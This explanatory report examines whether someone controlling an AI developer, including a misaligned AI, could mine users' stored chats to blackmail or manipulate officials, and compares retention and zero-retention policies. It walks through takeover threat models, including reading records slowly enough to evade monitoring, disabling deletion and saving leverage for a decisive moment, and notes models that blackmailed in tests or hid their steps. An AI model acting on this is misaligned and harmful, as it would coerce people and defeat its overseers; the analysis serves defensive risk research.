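# User conversation data as intelligence and leverage for a compromised AI developer

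## What an AI developer holds, and what it means for one to be compromised

An AI developer is a company that trains large AI models and, in most cases, also runs them for users. OpenAI does this with ChatGPT, Google with Gemini, and Anthropic with Claude. The models run on machines that the company owns or rents, not on the user's phone or laptop. Each question is sent to those machines, and the company usually keeps a copy of both the question and the answer. Over a year or two, the copies can add up to a fairly intimate file on a user, with, for example, a medical worry, a draft resignation letter and a contract they wanted summarised.

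Such files raise the ordinary privacy worries about advertising, leaks and subpoenas. Some writers on AI takeover, a scenario in which AI systems gain power that people cannot take back, have also asked whether a misaligned AI or a person who gained control of one developer could use the records to blackmail or manipulate people outside the company, such as ministers, regulators or the staff of rival firms.

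### How many people write to these systems

OpenAI told reporters on 2 December 2026 that ChatGPT has more than 1.2 billion weekly users and that more than 100 million people pay for it, according to Mediasat's *ChatGPT tops 100 million paid users as OpenAI expands dots agents* (2026). The paying total includes both private subscribers and seats that employers buy, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 称 ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿* (2026), which also lists OpenAI's count of 100 million weekly users in November 2023.

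In October 2026, Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said the Gemini app had one billion users, according to Associated Press' *Google misses revenue expectations, Alphabet stock sinks in early after-hours trading* (2026). *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn* (Rijo, 2026) specifies that this is a monthly count. In the autumn of 2025, Meta said more than a billion people used its own assistant each month, according to TVN24's *Globalny fenomen. Ponad miliard każdego tygodnia*. As the Polish report cautions, these monthly counts are not directly comparable with OpenAI's weekly one.

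AI developers also hold conversation data from businesses. OpenAI said in a post that more than two million businesses use its products, according to The Korea Times' *OpenAI says has more than 1 billion active users* (2026). Anthropic, which focuses on business clients, has disclosed about 40 million customers. More than half of the Fortune 500 each brought it at least $100,000 in revenue over twelve months, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus*.

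It is less clear what developers hold from officials' conversations. Apollo Research's *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* reports that GenAI.mil, the US military's AI platform, has reached over 1.3 million users, and that AI models now run on classified American networks. This is good evidence that official work has moved onto AI models, but poor evidence that developers hold the resulting records, because a model on a closed government network would normally leave its logs inside that network. User counts also don't measure how sensitive the conversations are, since a user who asks only for recipes counts the same as one who pastes in a cabinet paper.

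### The path of a message

Suppose an official uploads a draft letter as a PDF and asks an AI assistant to make it less angry. The app encrypts her request and the draft before sending them, and a server decrypts them when they arrive. The developer either owns that server or rents it from a cloud company. The server also looks up her account, which links the text to her email address, often her phone number, and her payment details if she subscribes.

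Next, the developer's software assembles the text the model will read. A language model retains nothing between messages, so with every message the software must again supply the developer's standing instructions, the earlier turns of the conversation, the text of the PDF, and perhaps a few notes from past conversations. It splits all this into tokens (fragments averaging about three-quarters of an English word) and converts them into numbers. The model computes which token is likely to come next, the software appends one, and the two steps repeat until the reply is complete. Smaller models called safety classifiers may check the request and the reply for signs of trouble, such as talk of suicide or a request for help with a weapon.

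By the time the softened letter appears on her screen, the exchange has left several records. The developer stores the chat log, including the uploaded file, so that she can come back to it next week. The assistant may also have written a memory entry, a short note such as "works at the finance ministry, in dispute with her deputy". This note is already a summary, and it can be kept longer than the conversation it came from. The classifiers also leave results, usually a score or a label, and a high score can send the conversation to a human reviewer. Even a label alone can be sensitive, since a flag for self-harm amounts to a statement about somebody's health.

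If she had first asked the assistant to find the earlier correspondence, it would have worked as an agent, a system that carries out a task in several steps with tools. An agent gets into a mailbox through a connector, a standing permission to read or act in the user's accounts. The agent trace records each step and whatever came back, so the developer also receives text that nobody typed into a chat box, including emails from people who have never used the assistant. OpenAI introduced agents called "dots" in September 2026 and has since extended them to its $20-a-month plan. Without waiting for a request, they watch connected email and calendars for changes the user may have missed, Mediasat reports, and with permission they sign in to websites with the user's saved passwords.

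How long any of this lasts, the retention period, depends on the product, the settings and the contract.

### Stored records and live traffic

Encryption can protect the official's letter in transit and on the developer's disks, but not from the model, which works on patterns in text that good encryption removes. An encrypted messenger such as Signal passes messages between users' phones without being able to read them. With an assistant, the company's own machine is the other end of the conversation. Cryptographers have methods for computing on data that stays encrypted, but these are far too slow for a large model with millions of users. Some chips can isolate their memory from the rest of the machine, so fewer people can see the text, but it is still readable inside that memory.

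A developer is therefore exposed in two ways, through the records it has already stored and through the live traffic that passes through its servers from now on. Customers can limit what is stored by deleting chats, signing a zero-data-retention contract (under which the developer, with exceptions, keeps no prompts or outputs after processing), or holding the encryption keys themselves. None of these measures removes text from live traffic, so whoever controlled the machines that run the model could still copy it as it passed through, regardless of the contract.

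A thief with one night of access, however, might take years of stored records, whereas live traffic is useful only to someone who keeps their access. The two also overlap. When the official returns to an old conversation and adds a line, the software sends the earlier turns through the model again, so stored text becomes live traffic.

### Who might be in control

A compromised developer is an AI company whose systems are under the effective control of a misaligned AI, a disloyal insider or an outside intruder. Effective control means being able to read users' conversation records at will, or to change what the models do, while the rest of the company does not notice or cannot stop it. A single leaked batch of chats does not make a developer compromised in this sense.

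An AI is misaligned when its goals or behaviour depart from what its developers intended. The danger to a developer's own records comes mainly from internal deployment, which *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) defines as making an AI system available exclusively to the organisation that developed it. Companies often use new models on their own code before releasing them; OpenAI had GPT-4 in-house for six months before its release. Stix and colleagues argue that such models may run with weaker safeguards than the public versions, because safeguards tend to reduce capability and because the company's reputation is less at stake when a model is used internally. The models may also have more access to internal tools, databases and the code base, with permission to change code as well as read it. Database access is the obvious risk to user records, but permission to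 change code may matter more, since the code determines what gets stored and who can open it. Much of this is conjecture, as Stix and colleagues concede, because there is no public evidence about what access internal models have.

In September 2026, OpenAI canceled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which strayed too often from its instructions and did not always disclose the steps it took, according to TVN24, citing a Wall Street Journal report. The case gives some support to the idea that a model could try to seize control of its developer, though this behavior is far less serious than planning to do so. The decision not to release the model publicly also doesn't show whether OpenAI uses it internally.

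In a memorandum about government agencies, Apollo Research treats a misaligned model as an insider because it has authorised access and may use that access to do harm. The memorandum calls this risk "functionally indistinguishable" from the risk that human staff pose. The comparison applies reasonably well to access at AI developers, but not to speed, because a model can read far faster than a person. A person who reads 250 words a minute for eight hours a day reads 120,000 words, or perhaps 250 conversations. At that rate, reading one conversation from each of ChatGPT's weekly users would take about thirteen thousand years.

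A model inside the developer could use the developer's own hardware to read stored conversations. OpenAI said earlier in 2026 that its API, the channel through which other companies' software calls its models, handled more than 15 billion tokens a minute, and Rijo gives nearly 32 billion for Google's. If each of ChatGPT's weekly users had ten thousand words in storage, an illustrative figure, a system using OpenAI's whole API capacity could read them all in about eighteen hours, but customers would lose their service and everybody would notice. Using one per cent of the capacity, it would take about two and a half months. A misaligned AI can therefore read nearly everything quickly, but the need for secrecy slows it down. Staff who catch it can cut its access, retrain it or switch it off, so until it is beyond their reach it has to keep its reading below the level that monitoring would detect.

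A disloyal insider can read only at human speed, but that matters less when the goal is to ruin one minister, which requires looking up only one name. The pool of possible insiders is fairly small. *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, by the blogger thezvi, cites a headcount of about 5,300 from the company's prospectus, and presumably only some of those people can open a customer's chats. An insider could also have a model do the reading. A public model might refuse, but developers keep "helpful-only" models for research, which Stix and colleagues describe as complying with every request, including harmful ones. The main risks to the insider are access logs and curious colleagues, and the need to hide lasts as long as the job does. A chief executive who could order the search would have less to hide from.

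An outside intruder, such as a foreign intelligence service or a criminal group, may get in quickly but then has to find its way around unfamiliar systems and copy the records out. After that, it can read them at leisure with its own models, and discovering the theft no longer does the victims much good. The intruder needs to stay hidden only until the records are out, unless it wants live traffic, in which case it must stay hidden for as long as it listens. Stix and colleagues describe intruders who steal the model or run hidden jobs on the company's machines. Their examples don't include user records, though the same access might well allow an intruder to take those too.

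These cases overlap in practice. An intruder with a stolen password looks like an employee. Stix and colleagues also mention an employee who tampers with training so that later generations of the model stay loyal to that employee, which involves both a disloyal insider and a misaligned AI.

### Blackmail and targeted manipulation

Leverage is any means of changing a person's conduct by using what one knows about them. Blackmail is the crude form, a threat to reveal a closely kept secret unless the target complies. It is risky for a compromised developer because each threat tells the target that somebody has the secret, which gives one more person a reason to go to the police. According to the Wall Street Journal, as quoted by thezvi, Anthropic's prospectus lists possible blackmail by uncontrolled models among its risk factors. Companies put nearly everything that could go wrong into a prospectus,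 so the entry reflects legal caution more than likelihood.

Targeted manipulation is influence fitted to one person's known beliefs, needs or weaknesses, without an open threat. It doesn't require a shameful secret and can draw on a long run of unremarkable emails, whereas a single email may be enough for blackmail. If the official's assistant inferred from months of letters that she dreads losing face before her minister, it could present its controller's preferred option as the one that would spare her embarrassment. To her, this would look like ordinary advice. A compromised developer is unusually well placed to do this because it holds the file on her and also writes the replies she reads. However, the manipulator may never find out whether the advice changed anything.

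### Which evidence bears on which question

Whether any of this could work depends on several separate factual questions. Privacy policies and contracts describe what a developer keeps and what its staff can open. Court records show whether deleted chats stay deleted once a judge gets involved, and who else can read them. Incident reports bear on whether an intruder or a rogue system would reach the records at all. Studies of real conversations bear on whether the records contain anything that could be used to threaten someone.

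Controlled experiments test whether a model can find secrets in a large body of text, whether it will resort to blackmail, and whether personal information makes it more persuasive. Apollo Research cautions that a model that misbehaves in an adversarial test will not necessarily do so once deployed. The evidence on whether people give in to someone who holds their secrets comes from recorded cases of coercion, most of which involve no AI.

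## The argument that user records could extend a takeover beyond the developer

A misaligned AI or a disloyal executive in control of an AI company would still have to win over, mislead or frighten some of the people who run courts, ministries, armies and rival companies to gain control of a country. The worry is that user records might help with this. Writers on AI takeover have made most parts of this argument, but in separate places and usually in passing.

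### Blackmail and surveillance in writing on takeover

*AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (Karnofsky, 2022) argues that AIs no smarter than people could overpower humanity if there were enough of them. Karnofsky assumes that the AIs coordinate against humans and asks only whether they would win. He bases his estimate of their numbers on the fact that training a model takes far more computation than running it. If training the first human-level system takes 10^30 arithmetic operations, and running one copy takes 10^14 operations a second, the computers that trained it could supply 10^16 seconds of running time, enough for about 300 million copies to work for a year.

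These copies would run on servers that people can switch off, so Karnofsky supposes that they would look for property of their own, an "AI headquarters". The AIs would need human allies to rent servers and buy land, and they might recruit them through manipulation, deception, blackmail and other threats, or sincere promises of better treatment later. Threats might also secure the cooperation of political leaders and of chief executives whose companies run many AIs. Karnofsky doesn't mention users' conversations or say what the AIs would threaten these people with, so a threat of violence would fit his argument as well as a threat to publish a chat log.

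*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) is mainly about coups led by humans, such as a head of state or the chief executive of an AI company. It lists three conditions that would make a coup easier: an AI workforce loyal to one leader, AI systems with a hidden loyalty, and exclusive access to AI that surpasses top human experts in areas such as persuasion, strategy and hacking. In one scenario, a head of state uses such AI to watch the population, run targeted influence campaigns and bring lawsuits selectively against opponents, until he can dissolve the legislature. The paper argues that governments often leave legal powers unused because they lack staff, and that cheap AI labour would remove that limit.

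The paper's main text doesn't discuss blackmail or treat a developer's user records as something a plotter could exploit. Selective litigation would require similar knowledge, though, because a prosecutor has to find an offence before bringing a case.

The omission may be justified. Davidson and colleagues mainly argue that rulers today depend on soldiers, civil servants and workers who can refuse orders, and that advanced AI could replace these people. A ruler with an obedient robot army would have little need to blackmail a general. Leverage over individuals would matter most earlier, while governments still depend on human cooperation, so the argument about user records requires less capable AI than theirs does.

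They also describe a way to influence officials without using any secrets. In another of their scenarios, most military personnel rely on the same AI adviser, and a few officers hack it so that it tells everyone a coup has already succeeded. The deception only requires the personnel to trust the adviser. Anyone who controlled a widely used assistant could try the same thing through live traffic, without stored records, so the records are less important than they first appear.

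One of their remedies is for AI companies to log how people use their systems and review the logs, together with each user's role and duties, to catch anyone planning a coup. This seems sensible when the company is trustworthy, but it could help a compromised developer, because the same logs would show which users hold important posts and what they have been asking about.

In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, also worries about who controls advanced AI, which he compares to a country of 50 million geniuses. One of the five kinds of risk he lists is that a dictator or a "rogue corporate actor" could use this country to dominate the world. He counts blackmail among the behaviours AI models have already shown. He also doubts that an AI would need a body to exert control, since people already do a great deal on behalf of others they have never met. Blackmail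 does not require a body, because a message is enough to deliver a threat.

Amodei nevertheless rejects the claim that training will inevitably make AIs seek power, and says people outside the field misjudge "how easy it is for clean-sounding stories to end up being wrong". The argument about user records calls for the same caution, because it holds only if several separate conditions all favor the controller.

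### The argument in six steps

Neither Karnofsky nor Davidson and colleagues connect blackmail to user records. Once connected, the argument runs as follows:

1. Access: someone has effective control of the developer and can read users' records.
2. Retention: the developer still has the records of people with political or commercial power, or those people keep using the assistant and so supply new text through live traffic.
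3. Extraction: a model can find the damaging or useful facts in a mass of ordinary conversation, and can tell a confession from a joke, a draft novel or a question asked for a friend.
4. Selection of targets: the controller can match accounts to real people and work out whose cooperation would help.
5. Use: a threat, or advice tailored to the person, changes what that person does.
6. Political effect: the changes in conduct add up to something the controller needs, such as a dropped investigation or a favourable vote.

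If all six hold, control of one company could lead to influence over institutions outside it. User records could not extend a takeover in this way if any one of the six failed completely, however strong the evidence for the others. For instance, an experiment in which a model blackmails a fictional executive does not show whether a real minister's chats still exist.

The steps are less rigid than they look in the list. If the controller uses targeted manipulation instead of blackmail, extraction gets easier but use gets harder to verify. The controller could also use the records purely as intelligence. For example, if a legislator's aide asks an assistant to tidy up the questions for a hearing on the developer, whoever reads that chat can prepare for the hearing without contacting anybody. This isn't leverage, but it could still help a takeover, and the victim would have nothing to report.

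### A worked example with invented numbers

The US Congress has 535 voting members. Every percentage in this example is invented, and serves only to show how the steps combine.

Suppose 60% of members of Congress, or 321 people, use the compromised developer's assistant, and the developer keeps records for half of them, or about 160. If one in ten of those has put something seriously damaging into a chat, a blackmailer could threaten about 16 members. If 30% of them would give in, the blackmailer could coerce about 5.

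The number of members who yield is 535 × *u* × *r* × *d* × *y*, where *u* is the share of members who use the assistant, *r* the share of users whose records survive, *d* the share of surviving records with seriously damaging content, and *y* the share of threatened members who give in. The formula assumes that the records are accessible and that a model finds every damaging passage and matches every account to its owner. If the model did this for only half of the members concerned, the figure of 5 would fall to between 2 and 3.

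The factors are multiplied together, so halving any one halves the result. Persuading half of the users to switch to accounts that keep nothing would protect as many members as persuading half to give up the assistant. The table changes one factor at a time and leaves the other three at their original values. The low and high values are invented, as the original values are.

| Factor | Original value | Low value | Members who yield | High value | Members who yield |
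|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Use the assistant | 60% | 30% | 2.4 | 90% | 7.2 |
| Records survive | 50% | 10% | 1.0 | 90% | 8.7 |
| Damaging content | 10% | 2% | 1.0 | 20% | 9.6 |
| Give in to a threat | 30% | 10% | 1.6 | 60% | 9.6 |

Changing any one factor in the table leaves the expected number below ten, but the changes compound. With all four factors at their low values, the expected number is 0.03, so the blackmailer would probably get nobody and the attempt would hardly be worth the risk of discovery. With all four at their high values, it is 52, nearly a tenth of Congress, which could decide a great many votes. The estimate varies by a factor of about 1,600, which is too wide a range for a forecast, and it is only as reliable as the evidence for each factor.

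One cannot simply multiply four figures from four surveys of the general public, because each percentage must apply to the people who remain after the previous step. A member who never deletes her chats may also be careless about what she writes in them, which would make damaging content more common among surviving records than among members as a whole. But a member with something to hide may have taken more care than most to keep it away from an assistant.

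The example also covers only the members' own accounts. If each member had ten aides (another invented number) and the same percentages applied to them, a blackmailer could threaten about 160 aides, and about 48 would give in. Aides cannot vote in Congress, but they can pass on a draft or quietly delay a letter, and they may also know the member's secrets.

For manipulation or intelligence, the estimate need not be limited to the 10% with damaging content, so about 160 members have records that might be of use. To estimate how many of them a controller could steer, the share who yield would have to be replaced by the share whose decisions tailored advice could change, and researchers disagree about how far AI can move particular individuals.

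### Rival developers

Several developers compete for users, which might protect people outside any one of them. Davidson and colleagues think a coup is much more likely if one project leads the field, because otherwise different groups can keep each other in check. They still see a serious risk with several comparable companies, and they expect fewer companies at the frontier as costs rise, AI speeds up its own development and governments centralise the work.

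Competition reduces the number of people whose records any one developer holds. If the 60% of legislators in the example were split evenly among three developers, and nobody used more than one, each developer would have 107 of them as users. The expected number who yield to any one developer would fall from about 5 to between 1 and 2. Using several assistants weakens this protection, because each extra account is another place where a damaging chat might be stored.

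A rival's assistant could also help defend an official against manipulation by giving a second opinion. It would be little use against blackmail, because although a rival with an equally good model can often match what a compromised developer's model does, it cannot delete a confession from that developer's records.

Karnofsky replies that the balance-of-power objection fails if AIs everywhere share goals that differ from humanity's and are willing to work together, because the outcome would then depend on the AIs' total strength relative to that of humans. This is a fair reply within his scenario, but the scenario involves far more than one compromised developer. If a disloyal employee controls one company, or only one company's model is misaligned, the rival companies remain obstacles and much of the objection still holds.

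### A handful of officials is not a government

Five legislators are less than 1% of Congress, so they cannot pass a law by themselves, and they command no soldiers. A person who complies out of fear is also an unreliable ally, who may confess if the secret comes out another way or the demands grow too large. Davidson and colleagues worry about AI subordinates because they would not refuse orders or blow the whistle, but a frightened official might do both.

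How much this matters depends on what the controller wants. Davidson and colleagues note that blocking or delaying a political action is often much easier than starting one, and that a chief executive could use political influence to delay an intervention against the company. A regulator who asks for another round of consultation might be enough. In Karnofsky's scenario, the AIs need even less from most of their allies, who can rent a server without holding public office.

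Past coups give this argument some further support. Davidson and colleagues report that sixty troops deposed the president of Dahomey (now Benin) in 1967 and that ten soldiers carried out the 1981 coup in Ghana. Coups this small succeed only if other forces stay out of the way. Davidson and colleagues list the intimidation of key personnel among the possible reasons those forces might do so, which is about as close as they come to discussing blackmail. Leverage over the two or three people who would have to order a response could therefore be more useful than leverage over dozens of legislators. But a coup still needs soldiers, and chat logs cannot provide them. The precedents suggest that compromising material could help a coup already under way, but they give much less reason to think it could start one.

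### Secrecy after the first threat

A developer's records are most useful to a blackmailer while nobody suspects that the developer is compromised, and every threat could raise that suspicion. In the worked example, if a blackmailer approached all 16 reachable legislators, about 11 would refuse. If each of those 11 had a one-in-ten chance of going to the police, also an invented figure, the chance of at least one report would be about 69%. Approaching fewer legislators would lower that risk, but fewer would give in.

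A victim who reports a threat would not necessarily expose the source of the information, since they might suspect a stolen phone, a former spouse or a talkative colleague before the assistant. Hiding the source gets harder as threats accumulate, because victims who compare notes may find that the only thing they have in common is the company that stored their chats. Customers could then leave, investigators could seize machines, and officials could stop using the assistant, which would also cut off the live traffic.

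Karnofsky considers a more general version of this objection, that people would see warning signs of a takeover and stop it in time. He expects some signs but doubts that they would be enough, because in revolutions and civil wars people can start fighting very quickly once they see a chance of success. This suggests that a controller might not use the records until a decisive moment, when exposure a week later would no longer matter. The controller would then use this leverage only once, near the end of a takeover, and would need to have nearly won by other means. A slow campaign of blackmail to build up power seems less plausible, because it would have to stay secret through each new threat.

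## How long developers keep ordinary users' conversations

For consumer accounts, free or paid, the argument's claim about retention depends on the developers' published policies and on what users delete. Employer-paid accounts usually come under separate contracts.

The table compares the rules in OpenAI's *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT*, Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?*, Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* (2026), Meta's help pages, and the answers xAI (2025) published for users of its assistant, Grok. A dash means the source contains no rule on that point.

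| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google | Meta | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Date | Undated | Undated | 5 May 2026 | Undated | 12 May 2025 |
| Ordinary chats | Until the user deletes them | No time limit given | 18 months by default | No time limit given | As long as the user wishes |
| Erasure after the user deletes a chat | Within 30 days | Within 30 days | — | — | Within 30 days |
| Temporary or private chats | Up to 30 days | — | 72 hours | — | Up to 30 days |
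| Use for training | If the user allows it | If the user allows it; de-identified copies for up to 5 years | While the "Keep Activity" setting is on | Yes | Unless the user opts out |
| Chats flagged for safety | Longer if security requires it | Text up to 2 years, scores up to 7 | Longer if security requires it | — | Longer if safety requires it |
| Chats that people have reviewed | — | — | Up to 3 years | — | — |
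| Saved memory details | — | — | Until the user deletes them | Until the user deletes them | — |

The rules for ordinary chats matter most because they cover nearly all conversations. Only Google promises to delete these chats automatically. It does so after 18 months by default, but users can change the period to three or 36 months or turn automatic deletion off. Archiving a ChatGPT conversation doesn't change how long OpenAI keeps it.

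In the invented example about Congress, the developer still had records for half of the members who used its assistant. Half is probably too low for consumer accounts, because most of these policies leave deletion to the user. It could be right if very many people clear their history, but the policies don't show how many do.

xAI's answers are the oldest of the dated pages. Its privacy policy of May 2026 has the same 30-day rule, according to ConductAtlas' *Deleted conversations removed within 30 days*, an entry from a service that tracks companies' terms. xAI has since issued another version, dated 11 October 2026, as ConductAtlas' *Right to access, correct, update or delete data* (2026) records, so details may have changed again.

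### Consent to training

In August 2025, Anthropic asked users of Claude's consumer plans whether it could train models on their chats, and gave them until 28 September to decide. According to *Anthropic Privacy Update*, the company "will retain" the data of those who agree for up to five years. Under the current policy, it "may" do so "in a de-identified format". The longer period applies only to chats that the user starts or resumes after allowing training.

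How freely users chose is debatable. Anthropic's page uses the phrase "if you allow us", whereas Stanford HAI's *Be Careful What You Tell Your AI Chatbot* describes training on Claude chats as the default unless users opt out. People tend to leave defaults alone, so an opt-out rule would probably lead to far more conversations being kept for five years than an opt-in rule would.

OpenAI promises to remove deleted data within 30 days unless it has already de-identified the data and separated it from the account. Its privacy policy, as quoted by ConductAtlas, ties this exception to users who allow training. At xAI, users who have opted out of training can still contribute to it by sending feedback.

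Anthropic leaves deleted chats out of future training, but does not remove them from runs already in progress or from finished models. A finished model is a poor source of someone's secrets, because training turns text into numerical weights, and a model reproduces particular passages only occasionally. The copies waiting in the training pipeline are more of a worry, because to leave a deleted chat out of the next run, Anthropic must be able to tell, at least for a while, which copy came from which chat. It may de-identify the copies late, or keep some link between them and the original chats, but Anthropic does not explain which on its retention page.

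### Copies that outlast deletion

If Anthropic's automated systems flag a chat as a breach of its usage policy, the company keeps the text for up to two years and the classifiers' scores for up to seven. OpenAI, Google and xAI reserve the right to keep material longer than usual for security or safety but do not say how much longer.

All four of these companies also make an exception to their usual retention periods when the law requires them to keep information longer. xAI's privacy policy, as ConductAtlas quotes it, gives the example of a court order. A court has already ordered OpenAI to suspend deletion.

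De-identified copies are harder to assess. In its *Europe privacy policy* (2026), OpenAI promises not to re-identify such data, but this would not restrain somebody who had taken control of the company. Separating a chat from an account also does not necessarily remove names from the text. A draft letter from an official may still contain her signature, her minister's name and the subject of their quarrel. Google keeps Gemini chats that human reviewers have read, along with related data such as language, device type and location information. These copies are much less convenient for a blackmailer than a labelled account, though some would still point to one person.

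Sending feedback can also extend retention. Anthropic keeps the data attached to a thumbs-up, thumbs-down or bug report for five years. Feedback sent to Google can include the user's last 24 hours of chats, including uploads and material from connected apps, even when the user has turned Keep Activity off. Google keeps reviewed feedback and the associated conversations for up to three years, disconnected from the user's account.

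Some copies survive because the user deleted the wrong thing. Deleting a ChatGPT conversation does not delete an uploaded file that the user saved to the Library. Disconnecting ChatGPT from a mailbox stops future access, but OpenAI keeps any emails that a saved chat already used until the user deletes that chat. Google likewise leaves material in the Gemini history when a user disconnects an app.

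Memory features can also hold personal details. When users ask Gemini to save instructions or details about themselves, Google keeps them until the users delete them. A separate Memory feature draws "personalized insights" from past chats and may use sensitive information in them. Deleting a chat stops Gemini from personalising its replies with what was in it. Meta lets users delete a remembered detail but warns that its assistant may still refer to it if it came up in a recent chat. Someone who wants the assistant to forget a diagnosis may therefore have to delete both the remembered detail and the conversation in which they mentioned it.

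### Who may read the chats

Google describes human review in the most detail. Trained reviewers, including some from outside firms, read a subset of Gemini chats to judge the quality of replies, suggest better ones and look for breaches of its terms. Google disconnects the chats from users' accounts before sending them to these firms. It also asks users not to enter confidential information that they would not want a reviewer to see, though Gemini can also read their email. Turning Keep Activity off stops review for product improvement, though Google may still use human reviewers for safety.

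At xAI, "a limited number of our authorized personnel" may read conversations to improve models, investigate misuse and security incidents, or meet legal obligations. Meta shares messages with "select partners" when its assistant cannot answer a question. On its Quest headsets, reviewers hear voice recordings at an altered pitch, which hides the speaker's voice but not the words. Meta keeps these recordings and their transcripts for up to a year if storage is on.

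Automated systems also read the chats. Anthropic's systems flag chats that appear to break its rules, and xAI uses classifiers both to enforce its terms and to understand how people use its services. A compromised developer would therefore already have software for reading conversations in bulk. These systems look for policy violations rather than compromising facts, but they need access to much the same text.

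Developers promise little about logging access to conversations. Google and xAI explain who may read chats but don't promise users a record of each time somebody does. OpenAI said that only a "small, audited" legal and security team would have access to conversations it had to preserve under a court order. Such audits would hinder a curious employee more than somebody who controlled the company and could choose the auditors.

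### A chat deleted on day 10

Suppose a user tells an assistant about an affair on day 1 and deletes the chat on day 10. A 30-day deletion deadline would then expire on day 40. The table shows the most that each developer could still have under its stated rules.

| | Day 11 | Day 45 | Day 400 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | The whole chat | Only copies under an exception | A de-identified copy, if she allowed training; anything it needs for security or legal reasons |
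| Anthropic | The whole chat | Only copies under an exception | The text and scores, if its systems flagged the chat; possibly a de-identified training copy |
| Google | The whole chat | Unclear, since the notice sets no deadline | A copy disconnected from her account, if a reviewer read it |
| Meta | The whole chat | Unclear, since the help page sets no deadline | Unclear, for the same reason |
| xAI | The whole chat | Only copies under an exception | A de-identified copy; anything it needs for safety, security or legal reasons |

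An account of an affair would not normally break a usage policy, so the copy most likely to remain at Anthropic is the one kept for training, which would exist only if she had training switched on. If training was off, nothing was flagged, she gave no feedback and no legal hold applied, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI should have nothing of the conversation itself by day 45, though a memory entry or a saved file might remain. If she had never deleted the chat, all five developers would probably still have it on day 400, and Google would delete it at about day 550.

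A temporary chat would have helped most at Google, which would normally have deleted it by about day 4. OpenAI and xAI could have kept it until about day 31. That is only nine days earlier than in the example, but she would not have had to remember to delete the chat.

If an intruder got in on day 20, the deleted chat could still be on the servers, waiting to be erased. The developer's own software does the erasing, so someone with effective control might be able to switch it off, and everything deleted afterwards would then accumulate without users seeing it. Switching it off wouldn't bring back chats that had already been erased, so deletion protects the user well against a compromise that begins after day 40 but poorly against an earlier one.

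### Promises and practice

A retention policy is better evidence of what a company has promised than of what is on its servers, which users can't inspect. Regulators can punish a company that breaks its published promises, which gives honest management a reason to keep them, but not a misaligned AI or a foreign intelligence service. Stanford HAI reports that Jennifer King and her Stanford colleagues studied developers' privacy policies and criticised long retention periods and a general lack of transparency and accountability.

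A right to delete is of little use to people who don't know what a company has taken, as a recent case at xAI, by then called SpaceXAI, shows. In one test, its coding tool Grok Build uploaded 5.1 gigabytes of data, about 26,000 times the 192 kilobytes the task needed, according to Axios' *SpaceXAI wipes customer data after Grok uploads sensitive information* (2026). Elon Musk, the chief executive, promised to delete all the user data the company had uploaded until then, but users had only his word that this would happen.

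In its California privacy report for 2025, the same company, now named SpaceXSI, says its privacy team received 65 requests to delete data and that it completed all of them, with an average response time of one day. This is mildly reassuring about people who write in, but the count leaves out deletions that users made in the app, and the company alone judged what counted as completed.

Meta's *Introducing a Completely Private Way to Chat With AI* says that nobody, "not even Meta", can read conversations in Incognito Chat, a temporary mode for WhatsApp and the Meta AI app. Meta's servers process the messages in a protected environment. If the design works as Meta claims, privacy would not depend on employees following a retention rule, which would be a considerable improvement on the other temporary modes. TechRepublic's *Meta AI Incognito Chat* (2026) cautions that questions about verification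 remain. If the developer is compromised, the main questions are whether the controller could replace the app or the server software with a version that copies the text, and whether anyone outside the company would notice.

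## Zero-data-retention contracts and customer-held keys

Businesses that pay for AI models can often negotiate stricter terms than consumers get. The strictest is usually zero data retention (ZDR), under which the developer keeps none of a customer's prompts and outputs after processing them. But ZDR has many exceptions, and since June 2026 Anthropic has generally refused it for its most capable models.

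### What ZDR leaves out

By default, OpenAI keeps logs of what customers send through its API for up to 30 days to look for abuse. The logs can contain prompts, replies and safety classifier results. Some features also store what OpenAI calls application state, the data they need to work, such as an uploaded file or the history of an agent's session. Zero data retention (ZDR) keeps the customer's text out of the abuse logs and, for eligible features, out of application state. Anthropic makes a similar promise not to store prompts or responses on disk after returning the answer.

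The terms in this table come from OpenAI's API documentation and Anthropic's *API and data retention*. A dash means the source contains no rule on that point.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Who can get ZDR | API customers that OpenAI approves | Organisations that arrange it with the sales team |
| Staff chat apps | — | Excluded, apart from Claude Code on the Enterprise plan |
| Agents that the developer hosts | Excluded; history stays until the customer deletes it | Excluded; transcripts stay until the customer deletes them |
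| Uploaded files | Excluded; they stay until deletion or a set expiry date | Excluded; they stay until deletion or a set expiry date |
| Text that safety systems flag | OpenAI may keep it after telling the customer in writing that a model no longer qualifies for ZDR | Up to 2 years |
| Images flagged as suspected child abuse material | OpenAI keeps them for manual review | — |

ZDR doesn't cover consumer plans at either company. Anthropic's exclusion of staff chat apps probably matters more for blackmail, because people are more likely to confide in a chat app than in software that processes invoices. An aide who uses her office's Claude app to complain about her minister has no ZDR protection, even if the office has a ZDR contract for its own software.

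Agents are the other large gap. OpenAI lists 28 endpoints, the addresses to which a customer's software sends different kinds of request, and 15 are ineligible for ZDR. These include the endpoints for agents, file uploads and conversations that OpenAI stores for the customer. Even eligible requests can leave short-lived copies. OpenAI keeps the results of background jobs for about ten minutes and spoken replies for an hour. It may also encrypt numbers that the model computed from a prompt and cache them for up to 24 hours to avoid recomputing them.

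A customer can also send data outside ZDR coverage by accident. Anthropic's API does not stop ZDR customers from using ineligible features, so a programmer at a law firm who calls the file-upload feature gets no error message, and the file stays on Anthropic's servers. But for customers with health data, the API rejects most ineligible requests.

Classifier results are a smaller exception. OpenAI promises to exclude "customer content" from its abuse logs, but it describes classifier results as metadata derived from that content, so a score may remain after the text is gone. A score for suspected hacking would be of little use to a blackmailer without the text.

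Without zero data retention, business records can last much longer than 30 days. When employees use Anthropic's agent apps, Cowork and Claude Code, on their own machines, Anthropic stores the session transcripts for six years by default so that administrators can inspect them. An organisation can set a shorter period. The transcripts may include documents and emails as well as code, which makes them more informative than the records of many consumer accounts.

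### The dispute over 30-day retention

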